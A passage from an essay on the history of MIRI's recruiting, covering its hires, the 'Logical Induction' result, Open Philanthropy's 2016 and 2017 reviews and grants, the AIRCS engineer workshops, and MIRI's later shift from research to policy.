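| First MIRI event | Hires |
|---|---|
| Research workshops, 2012–2013 | 7 |
| Introductory workshops, 2015 | 2 |
| Summer fellows programme, 2015 | 2 |
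| Workshops for engineers, 2018 | 1 |
| No event recorded before joining | 5 |

MIRI's recruiting channels overlapped. Four of the hires had been summer fellows and four had been research associates, and Garrabrant was running MIRIx events before he attended a MIRI workshop. By mid-2017 MIRI had hired seven of the 34 people it could have recruited from the 2013 workshops, or 21%.

Recruitment was slow. The ten hires who came through workshops joined the staff a median of about two years after their first MIRI event, and Herreshoff took more than four. MIRI made an offer to Mihály Barasz after the summer of 2015 and a year later still expected him to join (MIRI 2016), but he does not appear among the hires it announced in 2017.

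The team was also hard to keep together. In March 2017 it had seven researchers, and MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) predicted ten within three or four months. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced four arrivals and the departures of LaVictoire and Taylor, which left nine researchers. Both had worked on the machine learning programme, which Taylor led. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported that the programme's researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms, and that MIRI had cut back the programme because its problems seemed less tractable than those on MIRI's other agendas.

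### Garrabrant's route from UCLA

Before joining MIRI, Garrabrant took part in nearly every programme it ran. He was a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA, where he applied theoretical computer science to enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. In 2014 he helped to start MIRIx. In May 2015 he and Evan Lloyd, also from UCLA, attended MIRI's first introductory workshop, and a third UCLA researcher, Siddharth Bhaskar, attended another workshop the following month. The three later wrote a paper on logical uncertainty with Demski and others.

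At the May workshop, Garrabrant proposed the conjecture about proof lengths that Eisenstat refuted. Garrabrant returned in July for the summer fellows programme, and MIRI offered him a job. According to Malo Bourgon, he worked as a paid research associate before joining full-time in December.

MIRI therefore had months of evidence about him before he joined the staff. He had organised a group, suggested a problem that others thought worth working on, and continued to study MIRI's questions from another institution. MIRI would have learned much less about him from a single workshop, at which his main conjecture turned out to be false.

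### Logical induction

Garrabrant worked on logical uncertainty, especially on unproven mathematical claims. In late 2015 and early 2016, he and his colleagues divided the problem into two requirements.

The first requirement is that probabilities should respect known logical relationships. If a program outputs only one number, it cannot output both 3 and 7, so the probabilities of those two results should add up to no more than 1. The second is that probabilities should reflect observed patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should expect 8s and 3s equally often, even without a proof that they are equally common. The researchers found an algorithm for each requirement, but the simplest methods of meeting one seemed to rule out meeting the other.

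In 2016 Garrabrant found a single method that met both. According to MIRI, the idea came to him on his walk to work. He wrote it up with Critch, Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Taylor in a paper called "Logical Induction".

#### A market in mathematical claims

The paper describes a market where people trade shares in mathematical claims. A share pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of 0.3. Every day a reliable but slow process proves a few more theorems, and the market sets new prices.

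The traders are computer programs that choose what to buy and sell based on the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader's holdings have a value for each way the undecided claims could turn out that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

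The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

The digits of π illustrate this requirement. Consider an endless list of claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7", each about a digit so far along that no fast program can predict it. Suppose, as mathematicians expect, that about one in ten of these digits is a 7.

1. If the price of every claim stayed at 30 cents, a simple program could sell one share in each. For every 1,000 claims it would collect $300 and later pay out about $100.
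2. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the program could buy the shares instead. It would spend $50 on 1,000 claims and later receive about $100.
3. The program can limit its losses by starting with small bets and waiting for them to settle before it makes more. Its profits would still grow forever, so in both cases it would exploit the market.
4. The prices must therefore settle at 10 cents, the only level at which neither strategy makes money.

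The market reaches a probability of 1/10 without a proof that 7s make up a tenth of the digits. When the slow process works out a digit, the price of the claim about that digit moves to $1 or $0.

The same criterion makes the prices consistent with logic. Each digit is exactly one of the numbers from 0 to 9, so exactly one of those ten claims is true. If their prices added up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share in each, collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. The total must therefore approach $1. One rule could meet two demands that had seemed incompatible because a trader can profit from prices that ignore either a pattern or a logical relationship.

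The researchers also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It considers more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and uses a fixed point theorem to find prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

#### What the result gave MIRI

Logical induction also helped with Vingean reflection, a problem that MIRI had been about to set aside. MIRI had seen no major advance on it since an idea of Fallenstein's in late 2012, and had expected only limited progress in 2016. But a market of this kind can set prices for claims about its own future prices, and the researchers showed that it comes to trust its later judgements without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This solved several open problems about how an agent can trust its successors. In the October 2016 question session, Soares counted the result as serious progress on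 two, or perhaps three, of the five big problems he had named a year earlier.

"Logical Induction" did not give MIRI a program anyone could use, because its algorithm is far too slow to run. Its criterion guarantees that the market will eventually stop making a certain kind of mistake, but not that the prices on any particular day are good, which a designer needs to know when deciding whether to trust a real system.

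Logical induction did not explain how an agent should act, because MIRI still had no satisfactory account of what would happen if an agent took an action it will in fact reject. It also has nothing to do with working out what people value.

MIRI's ratings of its own progress varied by topic and year. On a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), MIRI gave its work on logical uncertainty and world-models a 5 for 2015 and 2016, but a 2 for 2017. It gave decision theory a 3 every year. In 2016 MIRI made less progress than it had predicted on getting AI systems to accept correction and on teaching them human values. These are MIRI's opinions of its own work, but they suggest that the people it had hired did best on the questions closest to logic and probability.

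### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky then led, examined MIRI's research in 2016 while deciding whether to fund it. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months for the review. It favoured the work of newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

The grant-maker's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah. Two of them read each of the four papers that MIRI had written up. The grant-maker also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Logical induction was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it, from a presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced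 AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated how the outsiders would respond. He published the estimates with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016).

| Result | Subject | Soares's forecast for external reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
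| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Self-reference in a program that checks proofs | 25% bad, 65% middling, 10% good | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Logical uncertainty, using the theory of computational difficulty | 40% bad, 35% middling, 25% good | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 20% bad, 60% middling, 20% good | Unimpressive |
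| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Probabilities that reflect observed patterns | 35% bad, 57% middling, 8% good | Unimpressive |
| Logical induction | Both kinds of demand at once | None | No external review |

Soares was right to expect a lukewarm response overall, but he gave the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good reception. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Soares gave at least a 40% chance to a paper that was not among the five, by Jan Leike of the Australian National University with Taylor and Fallenstein. It solved an old problem about how players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other.

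#### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" said the proofs had gaps and so did not establish the results, but suspected that considerable effort would repair them. Soares had said that this kind of objection would surprise him. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. Reviewers also thought the paper should have used existing methods and notation from its field. Soares defended some of the differences, but admitted that the notation was stranger than it needed to be because MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield".

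Another reviewer called MIRI's researchers smart but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer liked their general research area but not the particular problems they had chosen. Muehlhauser had hoped to avoid such shortcomings by recruiting more experienced researchers.

The other objections were about relevance. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, using logic only when it helped, and doubted that the difficulties of formal proof would matter to them. Soares answered that rules of thumb have to approximate something, and that if the ideal version of a method fails, the approximation probably will too.

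Another adviser wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably, not what it would do with unlimited time. As an example of better research, the adviser cited an improvement to Q-learning, a common way of training a system to choose actions. Q-learning tends to overestimate how well the system's choices will turn out, and researchers had found a modified version that corrects this and works better in practice. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

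Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs, neither of which reviewers could settle by checking a proof. As in his disagreement with Christiano, he thought alignment would be much harder without a principled understanding of how an AI reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of advanced AI people built first.

Yudkowsky had made a different argument before the reviews began. He expected any technique that ended up in a safe AI to have a simple core that might take three paragraphs to explain and that reviewers would believe they could have thought of themselves. He took difficult mathematics in a MIRI solution as a sign that its researchers were still confused.

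That may be true of good ideas in general, but it makes the research very hard to judge from outside, because progress could look like either impressive or unimpressive mathematics. It also fits awkwardly with MIRI's search for exceptional mathematicians. On Yudkowsky's account, the scarce talent is finding the right simple idea, and the contests and course lists did not measure that talent.

#### The verdict and the grant

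Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It described most of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and compared the total output it reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

The comparison is harsh, given that MIRI's research team had grown from three to six people in 2015 and had help from associates. But it covers only five selected results, not all of the team's work. It also measures the work's value by quantity, although MIRI had submitted two of the papers largely because of what their incompatibility revealed. Soares agreed that neither was especially interesting alone. The two papers became more important after they led to logical induction, which no external reviewer had been able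 to read.

Open Philanthropy was less certain of its other conclusion, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Some thought versions of MIRI's approach could still be valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

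As MIRI (2016) pointed out, all four advisers had helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed studying safety through existing machine learning methods. They were well qualified to compare this approach with MIRI's, but they had already chosen the machine learning approach.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, and its stated reasons for making the grant were mostly not about the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when few others did, brought new people into the field, and helped to start CFAR and SPARC. Part of the money also compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. However, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers reluctant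 to work on AI safety at all.

MIRI called most of the criticism reasonable, but was more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction. It acknowledged that its explanations might have been weak. In October Soares added that he had overestimated how many concepts he and Open Philanthropy's staff shared, which had wasted a lot of time. This was also a serious problem for recruitment, because if Dewey could spend 100 hours with the agenda and remain unconvinced, a mathematician who read a few papers at home was unlikely to see why they mattered.

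### The 2017 grant

A year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, now aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the previous grant and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

Open Philanthropy made a large grant to MIRI mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation among machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

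The funder's overall opinion had changed less than the size of the grant suggests. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, and Dewey published his own doubts about highly reliable agent design the same year. But the funder had become more convinced that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from everyone else's. That chance was enough to justify the grant because the funder was willing to take risks.

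The new grant is the best external evidence that MIRI's recruiting achieved what MIRI intended. "Logical Induction" had five authors, all of whom had come to MIRI through a workshop or the summer fellows programme before they wrote it. The lead author had joined the staff only nine months before MIRI told its donors about the result. But the evidence rests on one result and one enthusiastic reviewer, and it concerns the quality of the mathematics more than its usefulness for alignment.

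### Participants who worked on alignment elsewhere

Some people who attended MIRI's workshops made careers in alignment research at other organisations. The table below lists six of the best known, with their 2024 positions in the last column.

| Participant | MIRI workshops, with affiliation at the time | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | November 2013 (Freiburg); June 2015 (Australian National University) | Anthropic |
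| Jacob Hilton | November 2013 (Oxford); May 2015 (Leeds) | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |
| Owain Evans | August 2015 (MIT) | Truthful AI, a nonprofit |
| Victoria Krakovna | June 2015 and August 2016 (Harvard) | Google DeepMind |
| Evan Hubinger | July 2018 (MIRI intern) | Anthropic |
| Alex Turner | July 2018 (intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI) | Google DeepMind |

Several of the six were already heading toward these careers, so MIRI can't be given full credit for them. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which launched a year before her first MIRI workshop. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had selected Turner for an internship before he met MIRI's interns at the 2018 workshop.

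Leike entered the field separately, writing his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, before the Future of Humanity Institute hired him as a machine learning researcher. By February 2017 he was at Google DeepMind, and MIRI (2017) announced him as a research adviser. Evans was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute by the end of 2017. His only recorded contact with MIRI's workshops was three days in 2015.

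MIRI also chose people who were likely to succeed anyway, because it looked for ability and interest in AI safety. Competition for its summer fellows programme grew from 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018 (MIRI, 2018). Many of those people would probably have entered the field without MIRI, especially once AI companies and universities began to hire for it.

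Picking out the well-known attendees afterwards makes the workshops look even more effective. More than 70 people attended in 2013 and 2015 alone, and a fair test would have to follow all of them, including those who went back to logic, software or finance. It would also need a comparison group, which might have been the 37 promising applicants who missed the 2013 workshops. MIRI had judged them by the same standard, although those who attended may have been more motivated.

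MIRI's influence is clearer in particular cases. Leike's paper with Taylor and Fallenstein, which used tools that MIRI's researchers had developed, was accepted at a leading AI conference. Hubinger went from his internship to MIRI's research staff before he moved to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which had no stake in MIRI's success, believed that MIRI had inspired or helped a number of other useful researchers, but those researchers did not necessarily adopt its methods. All six people in the table went on to work mainly on machine learning systems, which MIRI's original agenda had largely left to others.

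## The move towards engineers and what followed

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

MIRI began its own work on machine learning in 2016 and assigned half its team to it: Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, who led the programme. Fallenstein, Garrabrant and others carried on with agent foundations, according to MIRI's plans for the year. MIRI explained on the EA Forum that the new programme was for a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which there might not be much time before advanced AI arrived and the technology might be hardly more principled than the deep learning of 2016.

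*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, started from the premise that it is hard to write down the right goal for a system, and that a system with a slightly wrong goal may do a lot of damage. In one example, a research team asks a system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computers and search through possible treatments, but not a plan to build so many robotic laboratories that they harmed the biosphere. The paper proposed eight research topics.

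| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training examples do not settle a new case? |
| Robust human imitation | How can a system learn to imitate people who are doing difficult tasks? |
| Informed oversight | How can a system help an overseer judge its work accurately? |
| Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system pursue goals about the world instead of about its own sensor readings? |
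| Conservative concepts | How can a system learn concepts that leave out very unusual examples? |
| Impact measures | What would make a system pursue its goal with few side effects? |
| Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has done well enough? |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can designers remove a system's default reasons to deceive people or compete for resources? |

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the first topic with an old parable in which the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so it had only learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and ask about such cases.

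Machine learning researchers already had a partial method, called active learning. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples and asks a person to label a new example that would rule some of them out. A picture of an American tank in sunshine, for example, would rule out the hypothesis that brightness distinguishes the tanks. But most of these methods assume either that the hypotheses are very simple or that future cases will resemble the training data, and the second assumption would fail if the Soviets started to disguise their tanks.

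The programme was more practical than agent foundations but still quite theoretical. Taylor and colleagues sought guarantees as strong as "no significant mistakes at all after a certain period". MIRI also staffed it largely with existing staff, including LaVictoire and Critch, who both had doctorates in mathematics.

The machine learning programme made little progress. Soares had predicted that the two headings covering most of this work would each score 3 for 2016 on MIRI's scale from 1 to 5, but MIRI later gave them a 1 and a 2. LaVictoire and Taylor left in 2017, and MIRI cut the programme back. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, an outside review of AI safety charities, called the turn to machine learning a mistake, but also a smaller change than MIRI had announced. The reviewer preferred agent foundations because people who were not worried about AI were unlikely to work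 on it, and few of those who were worried would do so outside MIRI.

### Shorter forecasts and the first call for engineers

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, sooner than before. More money and talent were going into AI, and leading groups openly aimed to build AGI. Programs for the board game Go had been unable to beat even the weakest professionals under standard rules, but within months DeepMind's AlphaGo was dominating the best professionals without any large new idea. MIRI's researchers did not agree on when AGI would arrive, and their combined estimate still gave a medium to high probability that it would not arrive by 2035.

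MIRI concluded that few important new groups would have time to enter the field, so its relationships with existing ones such as OpenAI and DeepMind mattered more. It also concluded that the first AGI was more likely to resemble current machine learning, so research that assumed this was more likely to pay off. It then started some very preliminary projects, which it planned to keep private until at least late 2017, and advertised for software engineers to build and test ideas quickly.

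Under the same plan, MIRI reduced its events budget in favour of internal retreats. It held fewer events like the 2015 summer workshops and the 2016 colloquium, which had brought in the mathematicians.

That summer MIRI ran a training trial for prospective engineers and hired one of them. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) named programming ability and "value alignment", or sharing MIRI's aims, as its two main criteria for engineers. It hoped to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, mostly engineers. It had earlier planned to grow slowly to 13 to 17 researchers and then stop. MIRI thought engineers would be easier to find because they could carry out experiments others had designed, while pure researchers had to work very independently.

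MIRI could also afford to hire engineers. It raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total. About 42% of that came in cryptocurrency, during a boom in cryptocurrency prices.

### Deconfusion

MIRI first explained the new research at length in November 2018, when Soares (2018) described its purpose in *2018 Update* as "deconfusion". He meant becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

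His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. At 20 he no longer found this confusing, although the best mathematicians of 1700, who were at least as able as he was, had been just as confused as his younger self. He had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. One person's deconfusion can therefore help everyone who comes after. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later put it into a few equations that any physicist could use.

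Soares thought people were still confused about alignment in this way. A chess or Go program won't take over the world however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a board. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but he could not say exactly what that meant. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is wrong about many things but is still reasoning about the real world, while a chess program is not.

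He also worried that engineers could build AGI without clearing up such confusions. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. It selected people for passing on their genes, but they turned out to want other things, including birth control. Engineers who trained a powerful system towards a goal might likewise get one that pursued something else.

This was largely the argument MIRI had made since 2013, that someone has to turn a vague question into a precise one before engineers can answer it. Soares said that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. But MIRI now wanted to attack the confusions partly by writing software. Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had each contributed ideas. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains neural networks,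 and to design it from the start so that people could understand and direct the result.

That choice fits awkwardly with the 2017 forecast that AGI would come sooner and would probably resemble existing machine learning, because a completely different foundation would have less time to mature and would face a strong competitor. Soares answered that systems built on the existing principles would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made them much more robust.

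#### Why engineers could help

Before 2017, MIRI needed people whose taste in research problems was extremely close to its own. According to Soares, researchers got more guidance from the new work as they went along. An engineer could find out whether a program passed its type checks, which test automatically whether its parts fit together, or whether a proof existed. So MIRI could be somewhat less strict about taste and use more people.

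MIRI asked for people who "natively think in math or code", at the level of a very good Google programmer. They did not need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning, and Soares added that they did not need "a 1-in-a-million test score". The bar was clearly lower than in 2012, when MIRI sought olympiad medallists. But MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, so it was still recruiting mathematically minded programmers.

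### Private by default

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

Soares gave two examples of what a theory of alignment might turn out to be like. The first was interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each result instead of a single number. It protects against rounding errors but does not make computers any faster, so publishing an idea like it would be safe. The second was probability theory, which people relied on when they discovered machine learning, even though it can't itself recognise a picture of a cat. An idea like that might help everyone build more powerful AI. Soares did not think anyone could reliably tell in advance which kind a new idea was.

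Worrying that results might be dangerous also got in the way of research. Staff reported that they held back from whole lines of thought for this reason, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Privacy also saved them time explaining half-finished ideas to people who, in Soares's experience, usually misunderstood MIRI's papers.

The first drawback Soares listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with them. Scott Garrabrant had shown what he could do by working on published problems for months before he joined. An engineer could not do this with research that MIRI kept secret, and could not easily tell whether the research was any good. Soares hoped to partly make up for this with other ways of meeting candidates, including a new series of workshops.

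### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI and CFAR began the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in February 2018. Each lasted four and a half days. The two organizations held about nine a year, and by early 2020 a typical workshop had around 15 participants. That would make about 135 places a year, compared with 55 across MIRI's five workshops in 2013.

Buck Shlegeris chose the participants. He had joined MIRI that year and divided his time between technical work and recruitment. Soares wrote that Shlegeris admitted only people he considered "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". Participants did not have to be computer scientists or want a job at MIRI. The organisers hoped some would go on to work on AI safety elsewhere.

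#### Arthur Milchior's application

Arthur Milchior gives the fullest description from a candidate in *AIRCS Workshop How I Failed to Be Recruited at MIRI*. He was a former postdoctoral researcher who had worked mostly on logic and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines. In February 2019 he saw a post in which Shlegeris encouraged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply. He did not quite fit that description and was not convinced that AI was a serious risk, but he decided to let MIRI judge whether he was suitable.

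He passed an easy online quiz and had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher, one about himself and one about computer science. MIRI then invited him to a workshop in California and gave him a programming project to do in 14 hours over two days. It paid him for the project, and he earned more in two hours than a French doctoral student earned in a day.

The workshop was less technical than he expected. Small groups rotated through the same classes, many of which taught CFAR techniques such as double crux. There were also sessions of "circling", a group exercise in which people try to notice and describe what they are feeling. One participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI. The small talk about mathematics and programming was often more advanced than the classes.

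In one class, Shlegeris compared the computing done by all the brains on Earth with the capacity of modern computers. The comparison suggested that a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a person, and that a future one could simulate the whole of evolution. He asked the group what was wrong with this. Milchior replied that a simulation would need an environment as well as brains. He also had a more basic objection, that programs do not work by default and somebody has to plan them precisely. He kept it to himself because he found it hard to put into words and thought it would probably not help him get the job.

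The possibility of a job made other parts of the workshop awkward too. To practise the CFAR techniques, participants had to choose a problem from their own lives. One of Milchior's biggest problems was that he needed a salary, and the person helping him with it might have a say in whether MIRI gave him one. A member of MIRI's staff told him to think of the event as a chance to socialise rather than an interview. Half a week after the workshop ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI had decided not to take him further for now.

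#### The organisers' replies

Shlegeris answered the post in detail. He thought Milchior was a very good programmer and had expected him to do well on the project, which he did. Before the workshop, Shlegeris's best guess was that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be right for MIRI immediately, but he invited him as a gamble. The workshop confirmed that guess. Shlegeris agreed that combining a workshop with an assessment was awkward and said he wished he knew how to do it better. He also thought Milchior had misunderstood several things people said, and Milchior accepted that this was possible.

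Milchior replied that he would have liked to know about the guess beforehand. He had assumed that MIRI wanted developers who would pick up the rest later. His confusion is understandable, because in a 2019 note in Soares's research guide, MIRI told programmers that they did not need to know anything about its research to apply for an engineering job or a workshop. A candidate could easily miss the difference between knowing MIRI's research and understanding AI risk.

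Anna Salamon thanked Milchior for describing what he had found distressing and said the organisers were slowly adjusting the format. Another reader argued that the process was a good way for people to find out whether they enjoyed thinking together, which an interview could not show. This reader also believed that most participants had a better time than Milchior did.

Edward Kmett, the Haskell programmer MIRI had hired in 2018, had attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to talk to computer scientists about AI risk. He was sorry that MIRI had not hired Milchior, whose knowledge of logic and automata had been exactly what he needed in one of their conversations. Kmett worked mostly on projects around the edges of MIRI's research, because some of what he wanted to do needed a lot of outside feedback and would not have worked in private.

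This is one person's account, and Milchior acknowledged that the rejection had probably affected it. He was also an unusual candidate for an engineering programme. Six years earlier, someone with his training would have been an obvious choice for a workshop on self-reference or Löb's theorem, and could have contributed before deciding what he thought about AI.

#### Retraining

Shlegeris also ran the AI Safety Retraining Program, which gave people grants to study machine learning for three months to help them move into AI safety. MIRI did not require machine learning for its engineering jobs, so the training was probably at least as useful to other employers.

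### How the selection changed

The table compares what MIRI looked for in its first mathematics workshops with what it looked for in engineers.

| Trait | Mathematics workshops, 2013 | Engineering recruitment, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ability | Strong mathematics, judged from a form and then at the workshop | Excellent programming; in Milchior's case a quiz, two interviews and a paid project came before the workshop |
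| Finding good problems | Highly valued, but MIRI usually supplied the problems | Still valued, with less need for a close match to MIRI's taste |
| Rationality | CFAR taught it at separate workshops | CFAR and MIRI taught it at the recruiting workshop |
| Commitment to AI safety | Unnecessary for a place, though MIRI found that committed people made more progress | One of the two main criteria for a job |
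| Trustworthiness | Less important once MIRI published more of its work | Important again because the research was private |
| Formal qualifications | Strong mathematical background | No doctorate or research experience needed |

The engineering process was a better test of technical skill, since a two-day project produces work an employer can examine, but a worse test of research ability. At a 2013 workshop, MIRI had watched candidates work on its research problems for a week, whereas at AIRCS it watched them discuss AI risk, which rewarded people who already knew the arguments and were comfortable with the style of conversation. Jacob Steinhardt had warned MIRI in 2013 about rating people by whether they accepted things that Yudkowsky considered obvious, and the AIRCS format made that mistake easier.

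Secrecy also brought back the original reason for wanting trustworthy recruits. Muehlhauser's 2012 list was for a team with dangerous knowledge, and by 2018 MIRI believed it might become such a team.

Hiring was slower than MIRI had hoped. Towards the end of 2018, it had grown by two of the ten research staff it wanted to add by the end of 2019.

### MIRI's own verdict on the new research

In November 2018, Soares wrote that none of the people involved expected the new research to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult, or the theory behind it was wrong. It was also going too slowly for the time he thought was left. Some of the staff moved to other projects,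 some tried to rescue the work, and some left because MIRI was giving up the research that suited them best.

MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Outsiders can't tell how much the engineers achieved with the money because MIRI published so little of their work. The secrecy was still a problem when MIRI asked the public for donations in 2025. One reader wanted a list of its recent results and what they had cost, and said that withholding most of its work might be reasonable with large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from everyone else.

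The public research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 came from two people it had met through its older, mathematical programmes. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" deal with the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The usual models take this boundary as given, but Garrabrant treated it as depending on how one chooses to divide up the situation. With Alex Appel, Vanessa Kosoy developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering, which is normal for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. This work shows that the mathematicians continued to produce results after MIRI had shifted most of its attention elsewhere. It doesn't prove that they did better than the engineers, because MIRI warned that its public work was not typical of its research as a whole.

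By June 2022 MIRI had stopped running AIRCS workshops. The research guide directed people with questions to Shlegeris, who had moved to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. MIRI's own needs were much narrower, and it often suggested that engineers who did not fit them apply to Redwood.

### From research to policy

MIRI changed direction again in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who had become its chief executive, said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among its researchers was that AGI was nine years away. But politicians and the public had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI had expected, especially after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI now saw a small chance that governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

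By then Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's two leading thinkers, doubted that any living person was able enough to solve alignment, including the top mathematicians MIRI had looked for in 2012. They believed that people should not attempt the problem at their present level of intelligence. Humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

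Not everyone agreed with the new priorities. A dissenting note in Bourgon's post argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term, and that it could use its experience of agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards. One reader worried that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work. Another was excited about the change but wondered whether staff probably hired for their technical knowledge could do a job that might need quite different skills.

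MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to continue their work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had lost hope that it would produce results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it a separate group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

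Abram Demski, who first attended a MIRI workshop in 2013, described the aftermath in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. Demski had been out of work for more than a month and had lost much of the first half of the year to discussions about the team's future, and then to grant and job applications. The applications had not yet brought in any money, and Demski had started asking readers for monthly donations but did not expect them to become the main source of income.

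MIRI has kept to its new direction. In its first fundraiser for six years, MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million and said that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022. It reported that its communications team had about seven full-time members in late 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller that year.

MIRI still recruits researchers, but now for work on governance. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) offered $1,200 a week for eight weeks of full-time work in early 2026, mostly remote, with the first week in Berkeley. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported that by the summer the governance team had six new papers ready for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares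 told the Brazilian magazine Exame that the United States and China should treat advanced AI chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. The article describes the book as the point at which he gave up on a technical solution.

### Mathematicians and alignment in 2026

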